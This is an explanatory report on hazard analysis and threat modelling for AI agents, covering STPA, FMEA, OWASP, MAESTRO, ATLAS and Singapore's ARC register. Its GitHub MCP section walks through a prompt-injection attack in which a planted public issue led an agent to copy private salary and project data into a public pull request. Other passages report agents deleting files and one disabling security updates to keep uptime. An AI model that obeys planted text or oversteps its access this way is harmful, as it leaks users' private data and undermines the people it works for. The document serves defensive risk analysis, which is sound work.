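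The two specifications cover most of the email column. The privacy rule forbids naming the appointment, and the notification rule covers both the missing email and the incomplete round of emails. The notification rule allows an early announcement if another email follows the update. Neither specification covers anything in the "update event" column. Doshi and colleagues offer the two rules as examples, and they mention that the agent could move important meetings or delete critical events. An agent constrained only by these two rules could still make the user miss a medical appointment.

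The last step of STPA is to identify why the agent would name the appointment. A plausible reason is that, as in the refund case, the agent lacks information it needs. The listing tool may give it every detail of every event but not who may see which details, so the agent uses the most informative explanation it has.

### Four enforcement tiers and a set of labels

Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to intercept each tool call and check it before it takes effect, so that safety doesn't depend on the model following instructions. They sort the rules into four tiers:

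- The **blocklist** contains what the software always refuses, such as private data going into an email.
- The **mustlist** contains what has to happen, such as one email to each attendee after an update.
- The **allowlist** contains what may go ahead without asking the user. The first email to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary.
- **Confirmation** covers ambiguous or high-stakes actions. The user has to confirm if an email should include private information.

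Doshi and colleagues use tiers partly because people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. They want the agent to ask only when a decision could lead to a loss. In the example, the agent asked about the harmless part of its plan but not the harmful part.

Rules in different tiers can conflict. One cautious policy in the paper blocks every email once the agent has listed events. Taken literally, it would also block the notices that the mustlist requires, because the agent can't find a clash without listing events. The team would have to choose a less strict rule, or have a separate program send a fixed notice.

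The software also needs information on which data are private and which tools can send data out. MCP has only a few optional annotations for this and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory. Each tool's labels would at least cover its capabilities (read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The software could then block data marked private from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. If the label for personal information is "unsure", the software would ask the user.

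The reliability of these labels depends on who writes them. Doshi and colleagues think an organisation can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but would need certification or a restricted list of vendors to trust the labels on other tools. The disclosure therefore has technical, organisational and ecosystem causes. The technical cause is that the agent was given unrelated events, and the organisational cause is that nobody decided what colleagues may learn. The ecosystem cause is the lack of reliable labels in a shared standard, which a single deploying organisation can work around but not remove.

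### What the Alloy check showed

To test the design, Doshi and colleagues described it in Alloy, a modelling language based on formal logic. Their model contains the steps of a run, the tools, the messages and the labels. Alloy's analyser then searched every possible run up to a fixed size for one in which private data reached a tool that should not receive it.

The analyser quickly found such runs without the rules, including one that leaked private data into an external email, but found none with them. It still found useful runs in which the agent created an event, rescheduled it and emailed the participants, so the rules had not prevented such runs simply by blocking everything the agent did.

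This is stronger evidence than a handful of successful trials, because the search covered every run within its limits. It doesn't cover longer runs or tools missing from the model. The analyser also took the labels as given, so a private event labelled "public" would pass. The analyser checked a design, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls. They also deferred the questions of how often users would have to confirm something and how much useful work the rules would prevent.

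They limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. For some high-stakes uses, they suggest giving the agent very little autonomy or not using one at all.

### Would an FMEA have missed the disclosure?

Advocates of STPA often argue that methods that examine one part at a time miss this kind of accident. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) attributes software-related hazards to software flaws, specification errors and uncontrolled interactions "rather than failures of single components". Doshi and colleagues chose STPA for a similar reason but didn't run an FMEA for comparison.

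An FMEA of the calendar agent might list the ways each tool and the model can fail. The listing tool can leave out an event or return an old copy. The update tool can change the wrong event, or report success without saving. The email tool can send a message to the wrong Bob or send the same message twice. The model can overlook a clash or suggest a time when Bob is busy. All of these belong in the register, but a team using STPA might not find some of them until the last step, when it looks for causes.

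The disclosure is not a failure of any tool. The email tool's function is to deliver the text it receives to the address it receives, and it did. Whether the model failed depends on how the team words its function, as with the shop's payments. If the function is "explain the change to the attendees", the email to Bob is a success, but if it is "tell the attendees what changed, and nothing they may not see", the disclosure is an obvious failure and the FMEA would list it.

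So the claim is too strong. An FMEA can find the disclosure, but only if the team has already thought of privacy when writing down the functions. STPA makes the team more likely to think of privacy, because they list what people could lose before they look at any part of the system. But a team that left privacy off its list of losses could miss the disclosure with STPA too.

The methods also lead to different remedies. The FMEA row would probably lead to a better instruction for the model. An analyst who asks what information the agent receives might instead change the listing tool so it returns only busy times for unrelated events. The agent would then have no appointment title to disclose, but it would find it harder to judge which of two events matters more.

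### Evidence from Google

Google has used STPA on software since 2021, and one of its incidents that year shows the kind of problem the method is meant to find. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, which the computing association USENIX published in 2024, describes a program that reduced the computing quota of services that weren't using all of theirs. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice that a change was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

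The quota program processed the figure it received as its designers intended. They had paid much attention to its calculations and less to its inputs. Google's engineers report that they often find this pattern and have since anticipated similar problems in many other systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports encouraging figures from an early pilot. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time meant half-time, that is five months of one engineer's work, a small effort to prevent four major outages at Google. But the estimate depends on a judgement, made after the incidents, about what engineers would have done with a warning. John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the pilot report that Mylius cites.

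Google's later account reports that each analysis took "engineer-weeks" and that the analyses produced hundreds of scenarios in total. It does not compare this with what the company's usual reviews would have found in the same time.

These figures understate the effort of learning the method. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day course on control structures was too short to teach people how much detail to include. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, places filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't try STPA on their own systems.

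The diagrams can be small. Holthaus writes that a typical one at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, and describes a four-box diagram in which the engineers immediately saw that a controller lacked information it needed. The calendar agent would need about four boxes, for the user, the agent, the calendar and the email service.

### Comparisons with older methods

Aviation has the largest collection of comparisons. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard assessments. The organisers then compared the results with safety events that neither the experts nor the original teams knew about.

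The experts found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. Withholding the events was a good precaution, since people can easily "predict" an accident they have read about. But the report, whose lead author is the same John Thomas, gives no count of the flaws each method found or missed, and most of its findings are survey answers from people who had just taken the training.

An appendix summarises 60 evaluations and uses of STPA. In one from 2017, separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft with STPA and with functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method. The standard method missed every scenario in five of nine categories of unsafe coordination, which made up about 45 per cent of the known scenarios. In the other four categories it missed 55 per cent. Together these figures imply that it found roughly a quarter:

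0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25

The comparison was biased towards STPA because the scenarios were ones that STPA had identified. A fair test would also count the hazards that only the other team found, but the summary doesn't include that count.

A case involving a Rolls-Royce engine control system provides stronger evidence. Engineers applied STPA after the system had passed its reviews and undergone two years of flight tests, and found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour. Similar control systems on other aircraft, approved without STPA, later shut down both engines on two occasions. Thomas and Van Houdt write that the causes matched those in the earlier analysis. The analysis came before the shutdowns, but the people who judged that the causes matched are advocates of STPA.

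In one comparison, separate teams applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system without knowing about its real incidents. Only STPA found the critical design flaws, according to Thomas and Van Houdt. In slides for a cooling system case study that also includes HAZOP, Thomas (2020) writes that the STPA results shown "are selected to show key differences between methods". That selection is reasonable in a lesson, but it makes the slides weak evidence of how much each method finds overall.

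The comparisons make it likely that STPA finds important hazards that the older methods miss, especially where software and people interact. They don't show how many hazards STPA itself misses, and none of the systems was a language model agent.

### When an analysis goes wrong

In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe a talented team of engineers who spent several years applying STPA to an important government information system but did not get the results the sponsor expected. Auditors scored the work against SAE J3307, an STPA standard published in March 2025, on a scale from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed"). Of the 70 items, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3. The other two did not apply.

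Thomas and Young attribute this to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviews. They acknowledge that the standard did not exist for much of the project. They contrast this with a US Air Force team that completed training and an analysis in one to two weeks, before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

The audit's explanation of that project is probably right, since a team that skips most of a method can't expect its benefits. But this kind of explanation makes the wider evidence harder to interpret, because if STPA is credited with successes while teams are blamed for failures, no result can count against the method. A deploying organisation should also consider how well STPA works when used by its own staff, who will often be new to it.

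There is little evidence on whether different analysts reach the same results with STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt write that several practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws in the engine control system, but they give no measure of agreement. Finding the same known flaws is also easier than producing the same list. STPA still needs a comparison like the one between the two English hospital teams, which showed how many failures each team had missed.

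### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA consists of asking the same four questions about every command, which is tedious for people and easy to hand to a language model. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), an early test of this idea, had a model analyse a simple water heater, and two analysts with STPA experience judged whether each answer was correct and useful. This kind of test measures how much of the model's output is good, but not what the model left out.

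*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts at applying STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work without human intervention. With carefully designed collaboration it could outperform the experts, although its results tended to be more conservative and less comprehensive. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant, but general prompting advice made no significant difference. The study tested ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, and later models may do considerably better.

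In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues tested a later tool on real analyses by engineers and researchers and reported a high degree of accuracy. Agreement with an existing analysis is useful, but it can't reveal hazards that both the tool and the original analysts missed.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) has the most detailed measurements. In the tool it describes, the model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each blank or explain why the combination doesn't apply. The model therefore can't omit any of the four types without giving a reason.

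Five models from different companies analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Each command can yield at most four unsafe control actions, so Claude must have listed an average of at least 45 commands per system, while GPT-4o could have listed only about 11. Much of the difference probably arose when the models drew the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues expect human analysts to differ at that step too.

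Repeated runs of the same model varied much less. Tetteh and colleagues reran four of the models with different random seeds, and in 11 of 12 cases the standard deviation of the count was at most 12 per cent of the average. But a model can leave out the same commands every time, so a team that gets similar counts from three runs of one model may still have missed some.

They also applied STPA to the tool itself, a step they call *meta-STPA*. This identified hazards such as a model changing between runs without anyone noticing, or the tool emailing a report that still contained errors. They used these hazards to derive eight rules for running such a tool, including logging every call and recording the model's version. They then checked whether models analysing the tool would reach the same rules. A pair of stronger models covered all eight, and a weaker pair covered three.

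Those scores may be unreliable because a program assigned them by searching the text for key phrases. A language model that scored a set of the analyses agreed only moderately with the program (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). An early result also did not hold up. Coverage of the eight rules had appeared to jump to the maximum only when the model received the tool's full set of written principles. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test under fixed settings, the weaker pair covered six of the eight rules with no principles and three with the full set. Further repeats suggested that much of the variation was noise.

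A separate experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards. Instructions specific to hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Qi and colleagues likewise found that prompts helped only when they were specific.

Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers analyse the same systems or score the models' work, and they say a qualified reviewer should stay involved. Until engineers check the models' work in one of these ways, a high count of unsafe control actions shows that a model is thorough, but not that it has found the hazards that matter.

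A team can run a small version of the test on its own agent. Two people separately draw the control structure and list the unsafe control actions before they see the model's list. If the model adds an entry they missed, such as "stops after telling three of five attendees", the team has improved its analysis with very little work. If only the people thought of the medical appointment, the team has learned not to rely on the model to find privacy hazards. Either way, the register should record which model and version contributed.

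## Threat modelling of an agent that reads untrusted text

The calendar agent disclosed a medical appointment although nobody wanted it to. An agent that reads text from strangers can also disclose private data because one of them planned it. Threat modelling looks for such planned disclosures, and a 2025 demonstration on the code-sharing site GitHub shows how.

### The GitHub case

GitHub stores code in projects called repositories. Anyone can see a public repository, and anyone with an account can normally report a problem in it by opening an *issue*. Only the owner and people with the owner's permission can see a private repository. GitHub provides an MCP server, a program through which an agent can read issues and files and propose changes to code.

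*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on a test account with a public repository and several private ones. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it. The account's user then asked an agent, Claude Desktop running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a *pull request* (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

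The GitHub MCP server acted through the user's own account, so the agent could read whatever the user could. The attack did not exploit a bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

The researchers ran this demonstration on their own test data, and Invariant Labs sells the kind of scanner it recommends. They report no success rate. One success shows that the attack path exists, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker would get through. Claude 4 Opus is also several generations old, and newer models may resist the same text. However, Microsoft's red team was still often succeeding with prompt injection against deployed agents in the year before June 2026.

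### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls as one run of text. The agent's software can mark where each part begins, and suppliers train their models to give the developer's and user's words priority over text from a web page or an issue. But this priority is a learned tendency that no program enforces. If an issue contains a sentence that looks enough like a legitimate instruction, the model may follow it.

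Databases once had a similar weakness, in that a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved that by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because an agent has to interpret the text it reads to be useful. For example, a bug report that begins "first open the settings file" may just be describing how to reproduce a fault.

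Filters that look for suspicious text help only partly. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack. Even a good filter has a problem with persistence. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of planted instructions, and a stranger opens 20 issues, each worded differently. If the filter's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

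1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The real figure could be lower if the filter detects what the attempts have in common, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Either way, the register should not list a 5 per cent miss rate as the likelihood that an attack succeeds.

### The data flow and its trust boundaries

A threat model of the GitHub case needs five flows:

1. A stranger writes an issue in the public repository.
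2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent requests the issues through the MCP server and receives the stranger's text.
4. The agent requests files from a private repository and receives them.
5. The agent sends a pull request to the public repository, where the stranger can read it.

The first flow crosses a trust boundary, from the stranger to the user's repository, but GitHub allows this on purpose. The third flow matters more because it places the stranger's words beside the user's request, where the model can mistake them for a command even though the stranger has no authority over the agent. In the fourth flow, the request comes from an account that is authorised to access the files, so GitHub's ordinary access checks allow it. The fifth flow takes private data across the boundary to the public.

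The attack depends on a combination that Willison, in the blog post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the three, because the attack needs all of them. An agent that can read only public repositories has no private data to leak. If it reads only text from trusted colleagues, a stranger can't instruct it, and if it can't write anywhere public, it can't leak data publicly.

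Someone who approves tools one at a time could easily miss this, because reading issues, reading private code and opening pull requests are all ordinary parts of a programmer's work, and each looks reasonable on its own. The reviewer has to look at what the agent can do with all its tools in a single session.

Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that follows directly from the diagram. Once the agent has read the issues in the Pacman game's repository, software outside the model blocks any request for a different one. This is more dependable than a filter because it works even if nobody recognises the planted text. However, the rule hinders legitimate work that spans two repositories. It also covers only GitHub, so an agent that can read a mailbox could still leak private emails through the one public repository it may use.

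### Three register rows

Suppose the kitchenware shop's lead developer uses a similar agent. The shop keeps a postage calculator in a public repository and the refund agent's code and instructions in a private one. Tracing the five flows through this deployment gives at least three rows in the risk register.

| Field | Disclosure | Tampering | False advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, and no software limits what it does next | The developer gave the agent write access to every repository and chose "Always Allow" | GitHub accepts issues from strangers, and MCP does not require a label that marks their text as untrusted |
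| Source of the cause | Technical | Organisational: how the shop grants permissions | Ecosystem: an outside platform and a shared standard |
| Event | The agent copies the refund agent's instructions into a public pull request | The agent changes the refund limit in the private repository from £200 to £2,000 | The agent recommends a harmful "fix" from an issue, and the developer installs it |
| Consequence | Fraudsters learn which claims the refund agent pays by itself | The refund agent pays large false claims after its next update | An intruder can read customer data on the shop's website |
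| Safeguard | Software limits each session to one repository | The agent gets access only to the repository it is working on; a second person approves changes to the refund agent | A person reads strangers' issues before the agent does |
| Owner | Lead developer | Managing director | Lead developer |

Invariant Labs demonstrated only the first of these events. The other two, tampering and false advice, differ in the last steps of the flow. Tampering doesn't need a public channel, because the damage happens inside the private repository. False advice needs no public channel or private data, only untrusted text and a developer who trusts the agent's summary. A team that checked only for Willison's three conditions could therefore approve an agent that exposes the shop to both.

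The managing director owns the second row because the safeguard is a rule about the access that staff may give their tools. The lead developer could tighten the settings today, but would also be the most tempted to loosen them when a deadline approaches.

In the third row, the shop can't change who may write on GitHub in general or what MCP requires. GitHub can help. In August 2025, it added a free scan for passwords and similar secrets to its MCP server's tool calls on public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scan would probably stop an agent from publishing a password, but probably not a salary or a refund limit, because neither looks like a password. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not fix the underlying weakness by patching its server, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also reports "no obvious fix".

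The one-repository rule in the first row would also block the tampering, because the planted issue and the refund code are in different repositories. If somebody switches the rule off to finish an awkward task, the shop has to reassess both rows, so the register should link them.

### What OWASP, MAESTRO and ATLAS add to STRIDE

STRIDE already covers much of this. The pull request is information disclosure, and the changed refund limit is tampering. The stranger gains the user's access, which is elevation of privilege. Repudiation is also a problem, because the agent works through the user's account and GitHub's records may show that the user published the data.

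The method is less helpful for describing the agent itself. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, a security firm's blog post, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and can be trusted in one exchange but potentially hostile in another. An analyst who draws the agent as an ordinary program may not consider whether it could follow instructions in the text it processes.

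OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, developed the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* with more than 100 experts and practitioners and published it in December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, covers malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decisions. In the GitHub case, the planted text replaced the user's goal of reviewing issues with that of publishing private data.

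OWASP, however, uses the GitHub attack as an example of the fourth entry, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which concerns compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents. The fit is slightly odd, since Invariant Labs stresses that the attack works even with fully trusted tools. A team that files the case under supply chain may spend its time vetting the MCP server, which was working properly, while the agent keeps its access to every repository. The shop would do better to file it under goal hijack and note the supply chain entry's code beside it.

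MAESTRO helps an analyst find parts of the system that the first diagram left out. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. Agent ecosystem

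The analyst assigns each part of the system to a layer, goes through that layer's list of threats, and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. The next steps are to rate the risks, plan safeguards, put them in place and monitor them.

One of Huang's fifth-layer threats is data leakage through observability, where logs or monitoring screens expose sensitive information. The five flows above contain no log, but a shop that worries about hijacked agents will probably start recording every tool call. The log will then hold copies of private code, perhaps where more people can read them than could read the repository. A STRIDE pass over the original diagram would have missed this new risk, which the safeguard introduces.

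MAESTRO's layers are still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review in June, with ten layers in three domains. A register that refers to "layer 5" should therefore record the MAESTRO version.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, kept by the American research organisation MITRE. MITRE worked with Zenity, a security company, on the catalogue's first techniques specific to agents. One of these, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, closely matches the last flow. An attacker gets an agent to send out sensitive data through a tool that can write, as part of an action that seems legitimate. The tool may be genuine, as the pull request tool was.

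MITRE's examples of such actions include sending emails, editing documents, updating customer records and generating images. The shop can use this list to check for ways data could leave, since a developer who blocks public pull requests might not think of the agent's access to a shared document. A related technique, *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers the earlier step in which the attacker uses the agent's tools to reach data or gain privileges. Placing the techniques in order shows several points where the shop could notice or interrupt an attack, whereas STRIDE only sorts the possible results by type.

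A small team doesn't need all of these for every agent. In the GitHub case, most of the analysis came from the data flow. OWASP's entry supplied a recognisable name for the threat, MAESTRO added the log, and ATLAS added the other exits.

### Mapping the workflow

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's general guidelines on AI security, advises system owners to identify risks from an agent's capabilities. They can do this, for example, by mapping the agent's workflow and finding the points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. The addendum, published in June after a public consultation in late 2025, then sets out safeguards for each stage of the system's life. Its worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

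For the shop's coding agent, a map might start with the request to review issues, then cover listing them, reading one, deciding what to do about it, opening files, writing a change and publishing it. At each step, the team notes what comes in, who could have written it and what the agent can do next. Once the agent reads a stranger's issue at the third step, the stranger may be influencing every later step, so opening private files and publishing a change both need a safeguard that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement.

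A workflow map contains much the same information as a data flow diagram, but it makes the order of events easier to see. An agent that publishes a change before it reads any issues is much safer than one that publishes afterwards, although both use the same tools and connections. The map is also easier for someone without a security background to draw, because it describes a job they probably know.

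Its weakness is that an agent chooses its own steps. The user in the GitHub case asked for a review of issues, and no reasonable map of that task would have included reading private repositories. The team therefore has to add to the map every step the agent's permissions allow, including those nobody expects it to take.

### The Five Eyes risk categories

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASD's ACSC, an Australian agency, published it, and CISA (2026), an American agency, announced its release on 1 May. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

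| Category | Example from the guidance | Does the example need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An intruder compromises a minor tool, inherits a procurement agent's wide access and approves payments | Yes |
| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on permissions from start-up, and an intruder uses it to reach billing and refunds | Yes |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts | No |
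| Structural | A small flaw makes several agents replan and hand tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources | No, though an attacker may exploit the confusion |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, something goes wrong, and the logs don't show which decision caused it | No |

Behaviour, structural and accountability risks clearly include more than attacks. The first two categories can too, although their main scenarios involve an intruder. Under privilege risks, ASD's ACSC mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the user who asks. Such a bot could reveal a medical appointment without an attacker being involved.

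The categories are useful for identifying risks but would make poor labels for sorting a register. The GitHub case involves excessive privilege, a configuration that let the agent act without approval, and records that may point to the wrong author. Risks from outside suppliers appear under both design and structure, so the shop can't tell from the category alone whether it can remove a cause itself.

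The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this would exclude a coding agent from most private repositories, which many companies will not accept. The shop could follow the intent of the advice with little difficulty by using two agents. One would handle public issues and have no access to anything private. The other would work on the refund code and never read text from strangers.

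### Harm without an attacker, and the need for expertise

Threat modelling starts with an attacker, so critics can fairly object that it will miss harm that nobody intends. With the shop's double refund, an analyst could check every boundary for all six STRIDE categories and find nothing wrong.

Newer threat lists also include some failures that don't require an attacker. In TechRepublic's summary, OWASP's second entry, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, includes agents that misuse a legitimate tool because a prompt was ambiguous or their access was too wide. Huang criticises older frameworks for neglecting agents whose goals drift from their intended purpose, but most of Huang's own examples begin with poisoned data or a corrupted agent and so still involve an attacker.

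The data flow diagram offers a better defence. Suppose the developer asks the agent to write a help page for the postage calculator, using the shop's other projects as a guide, and the agent copies private code into it. The code crosses the same boundary as the data in the GitHub case, though there is no attacker, and the one-repository rule would stop it. A team that asks what could cross each boundary, before asking who would want it to, will find many accidental disclosures as well as deliberate ones. It will still miss the double refund, because nothing in that case crosses a boundary it shouldn't.

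ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend threat modelling with up-to-date lists such as OWASP's and ATLAS, but they also call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" and recommend adding STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Dividing the work between threat modelling and STPA seems right. The shop would use STPA to find the double refund and a threat model to find the planted issue, then compare the two lists for overlaps such as the accidental help page.

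A small organisation may also have nobody who can build a threat model. Published lists and worked examples make this easier, and software can do some of the searching. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool that examines an agent's code and sorts the threats it finds by MAESTRO layer, so a team can repeat the analysis whenever the code changes. Invariant Labs also found the GitHub attack with an automated scanner. However, both accounts come from the people who built the tools, and a code scan is unlikely to reveal that a developer has clicked "Always Allow".

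The shop's staff can do much of the GitHub threat model without special training. They can work out who is able to write text that the agent reads, which private data the agent can open, and where it can send something that outsiders will see. If anyone can write that text, and the agent can open all the private data and post to a public page, staff know enough to restrict its access before a specialist arrives. They are more likely to need help with finding less obvious ways for data to leave and checking that the restrictions work. Specialists can't promise a complete list of threats either, as ASD's ACSC warns that existing frameworks may not fully capture some attacks unique to agents.

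## Singapore's public-sector register: from an agent's capabilities to scored risks

Threat modelling takes time and some skill, and a team has to repeat it for every agent. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, looked for a method that many teams could share, and in July 2025 published the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. Under the framework, a central team maintains one register of risks, and each agent's developers look up the entries that apply to it.

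Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, explain the method and apply it to two hypothetical agents. They believe that assessing every agent in depth is unsustainable, and that frameworks such as MAESTRO and OWASP's are too complex for developers without cybersecurity training.

### What makes up an entry

Each entry names the element of the system where the risk originates, a failure mode and at least one hazard.

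| Part of the entry | Choices |
|---|---|
| Element: component | Model, tools, instructions, memory |
| Element: design | How the agents are connected; roles and access; monitoring |
| Element: capability | 13 kinds of action, including searching the web, making business transactions, running code and managing files |
| Failure mode | The agent fails; someone manipulates it; a tool or resource malfunctions |
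| Hazard | Four for security, such as a data breach, and five for safety, such as discrimination or danger to users |

For example, the entry on websites with planted instructions combines the web search capability with external manipulation, and this risk can lead to any of the hazards. The entry on an agent that overloads a database with repeated queries combines file management with agent failure.

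In ARC, "hazard" means the harm that results from a failure, whereas an STPA hazard comes before the harm. A team that copies ARC entries into an STPA-based register should therefore put ARC's hazards in the losses column. ARC's failure modes are also much broader than those in an FMEA, where "the agent fails" would be far too vague for a row.

The 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 combinations, even if each includes only one hazard. Many make no sense. For example, instructions can't have a tool malfunction. Khoo and colleagues use the combinations to prompt ideas and leave organisations to decide which describe real risks. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* has 46 entries.

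### Why capabilities and not tools

A capability is an action together with the tool or resource that makes it possible. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* gives the example of an agent that can open a terminal but has no permission to run commands, and so lacks the capability to run code.

Khoo and colleagues argue that a register with a section for each tool would soon be out of date. Several competing services let an agent search the web, and they all bring much the same risks, while GitHub's MCP server alone lets an agent do things as different as reading a proposed change and committing code. Capabilities are also easier than tools for people outside the technical team to understand. A finance manager who doesn't know what an MCP server is will still know what it means for an agent to make payments.

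The drawback is that some risks depend on the details of a tool. If the kitchenware shop changes its payment company, the refund agent's capability doesn't change, so its ARC entries stay the same. But a company that confirms in two seconds would almost eliminate double refunds, while one that takes an hour would make them routine. The shop should therefore use capabilities to find the entries, then add the relevant facts about its tools.

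### Scoring two hypothetical agents

The developers rate the impact and likelihood of each applicable risk from 1 to 5. Impact depends on the agent's field and purpose, how sensitive its data are and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends on factors such as how easily someone could repeat an attack and how much access it would take. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, which Khoo and colleagues call a relevance threshold. A risk needs safeguards from the register only if its ratings reach both minimums.

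Their research agent plans a search, reads websites and writes a report on the user's question. Of the 38 risks that apply to it, 10 remain after the company applies its thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Those 10 risks call for 17 safeguards.

Their coding agent builds web apps for people who can't program and installs them in a staging environment, a test copy that eventual users don't rely on. It can also run code, change files and adjust system settings, so 48 risks apply to it. The company is more cautious, so it sets both thresholds at 3, which leaves 25 of them.

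| Agent | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Main reason for the likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A website contains planted instructions | 4 | 5 | Real cases exist, and the attacker needs no access to the agent | Kept |
| Research | The agent writes controversial content | 3 | 4 | A user can easily ask for it | Kept |
| Research | The agent's memory contains false information | 3 | 1 | Only the system's owner can change the memory | Dropped |
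| Coding | The agent deletes files or database tables | 3 | 4 | Other coding tools, such as Replit's, have done so | Kept |

Now suppose both agents have a risk rated 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood. The research agent's team drops it because their likelihood threshold is 4, but the coding agent's team keeps it. The companies agree on how serious the risk is and differ only in how much risk they will accept without further safeguards.

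GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide to using the framework, would drop the same risk for a different reason. In its example, the developers of a fact-checking agent multiply the two ratings and keep only risks that score above 3 × 3 = 9, which excludes a risk rated 3 and 3. They keep six of the agent's 35 risks. A register should therefore record the rule as well as the numbers, since "a threshold of 3 and 3" can mean two things.

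Multiplying these ratings has the same problem as the risk priority number. Separate thresholds avoid the arithmetic, but they can discard a very serious risk because it is unlikely. Both companies' thresholds would exclude a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, but keep the research agent's controversial content. The fact-checker's rule would keep the serious risk, with a score of 10, but would drop it if its likelihood were 1. A team could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5.

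Khoo and colleagues attribute the coding agent's longer list partly to its lower threshold, which may be right, but their published scores don't show it. The only risk they score for the coding agent, deletion, would also have passed the stricter thresholds. In their detailed scores for the research agent, no risk has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 3 or more, so lowering the likelihood threshold to 3 would not have added any.

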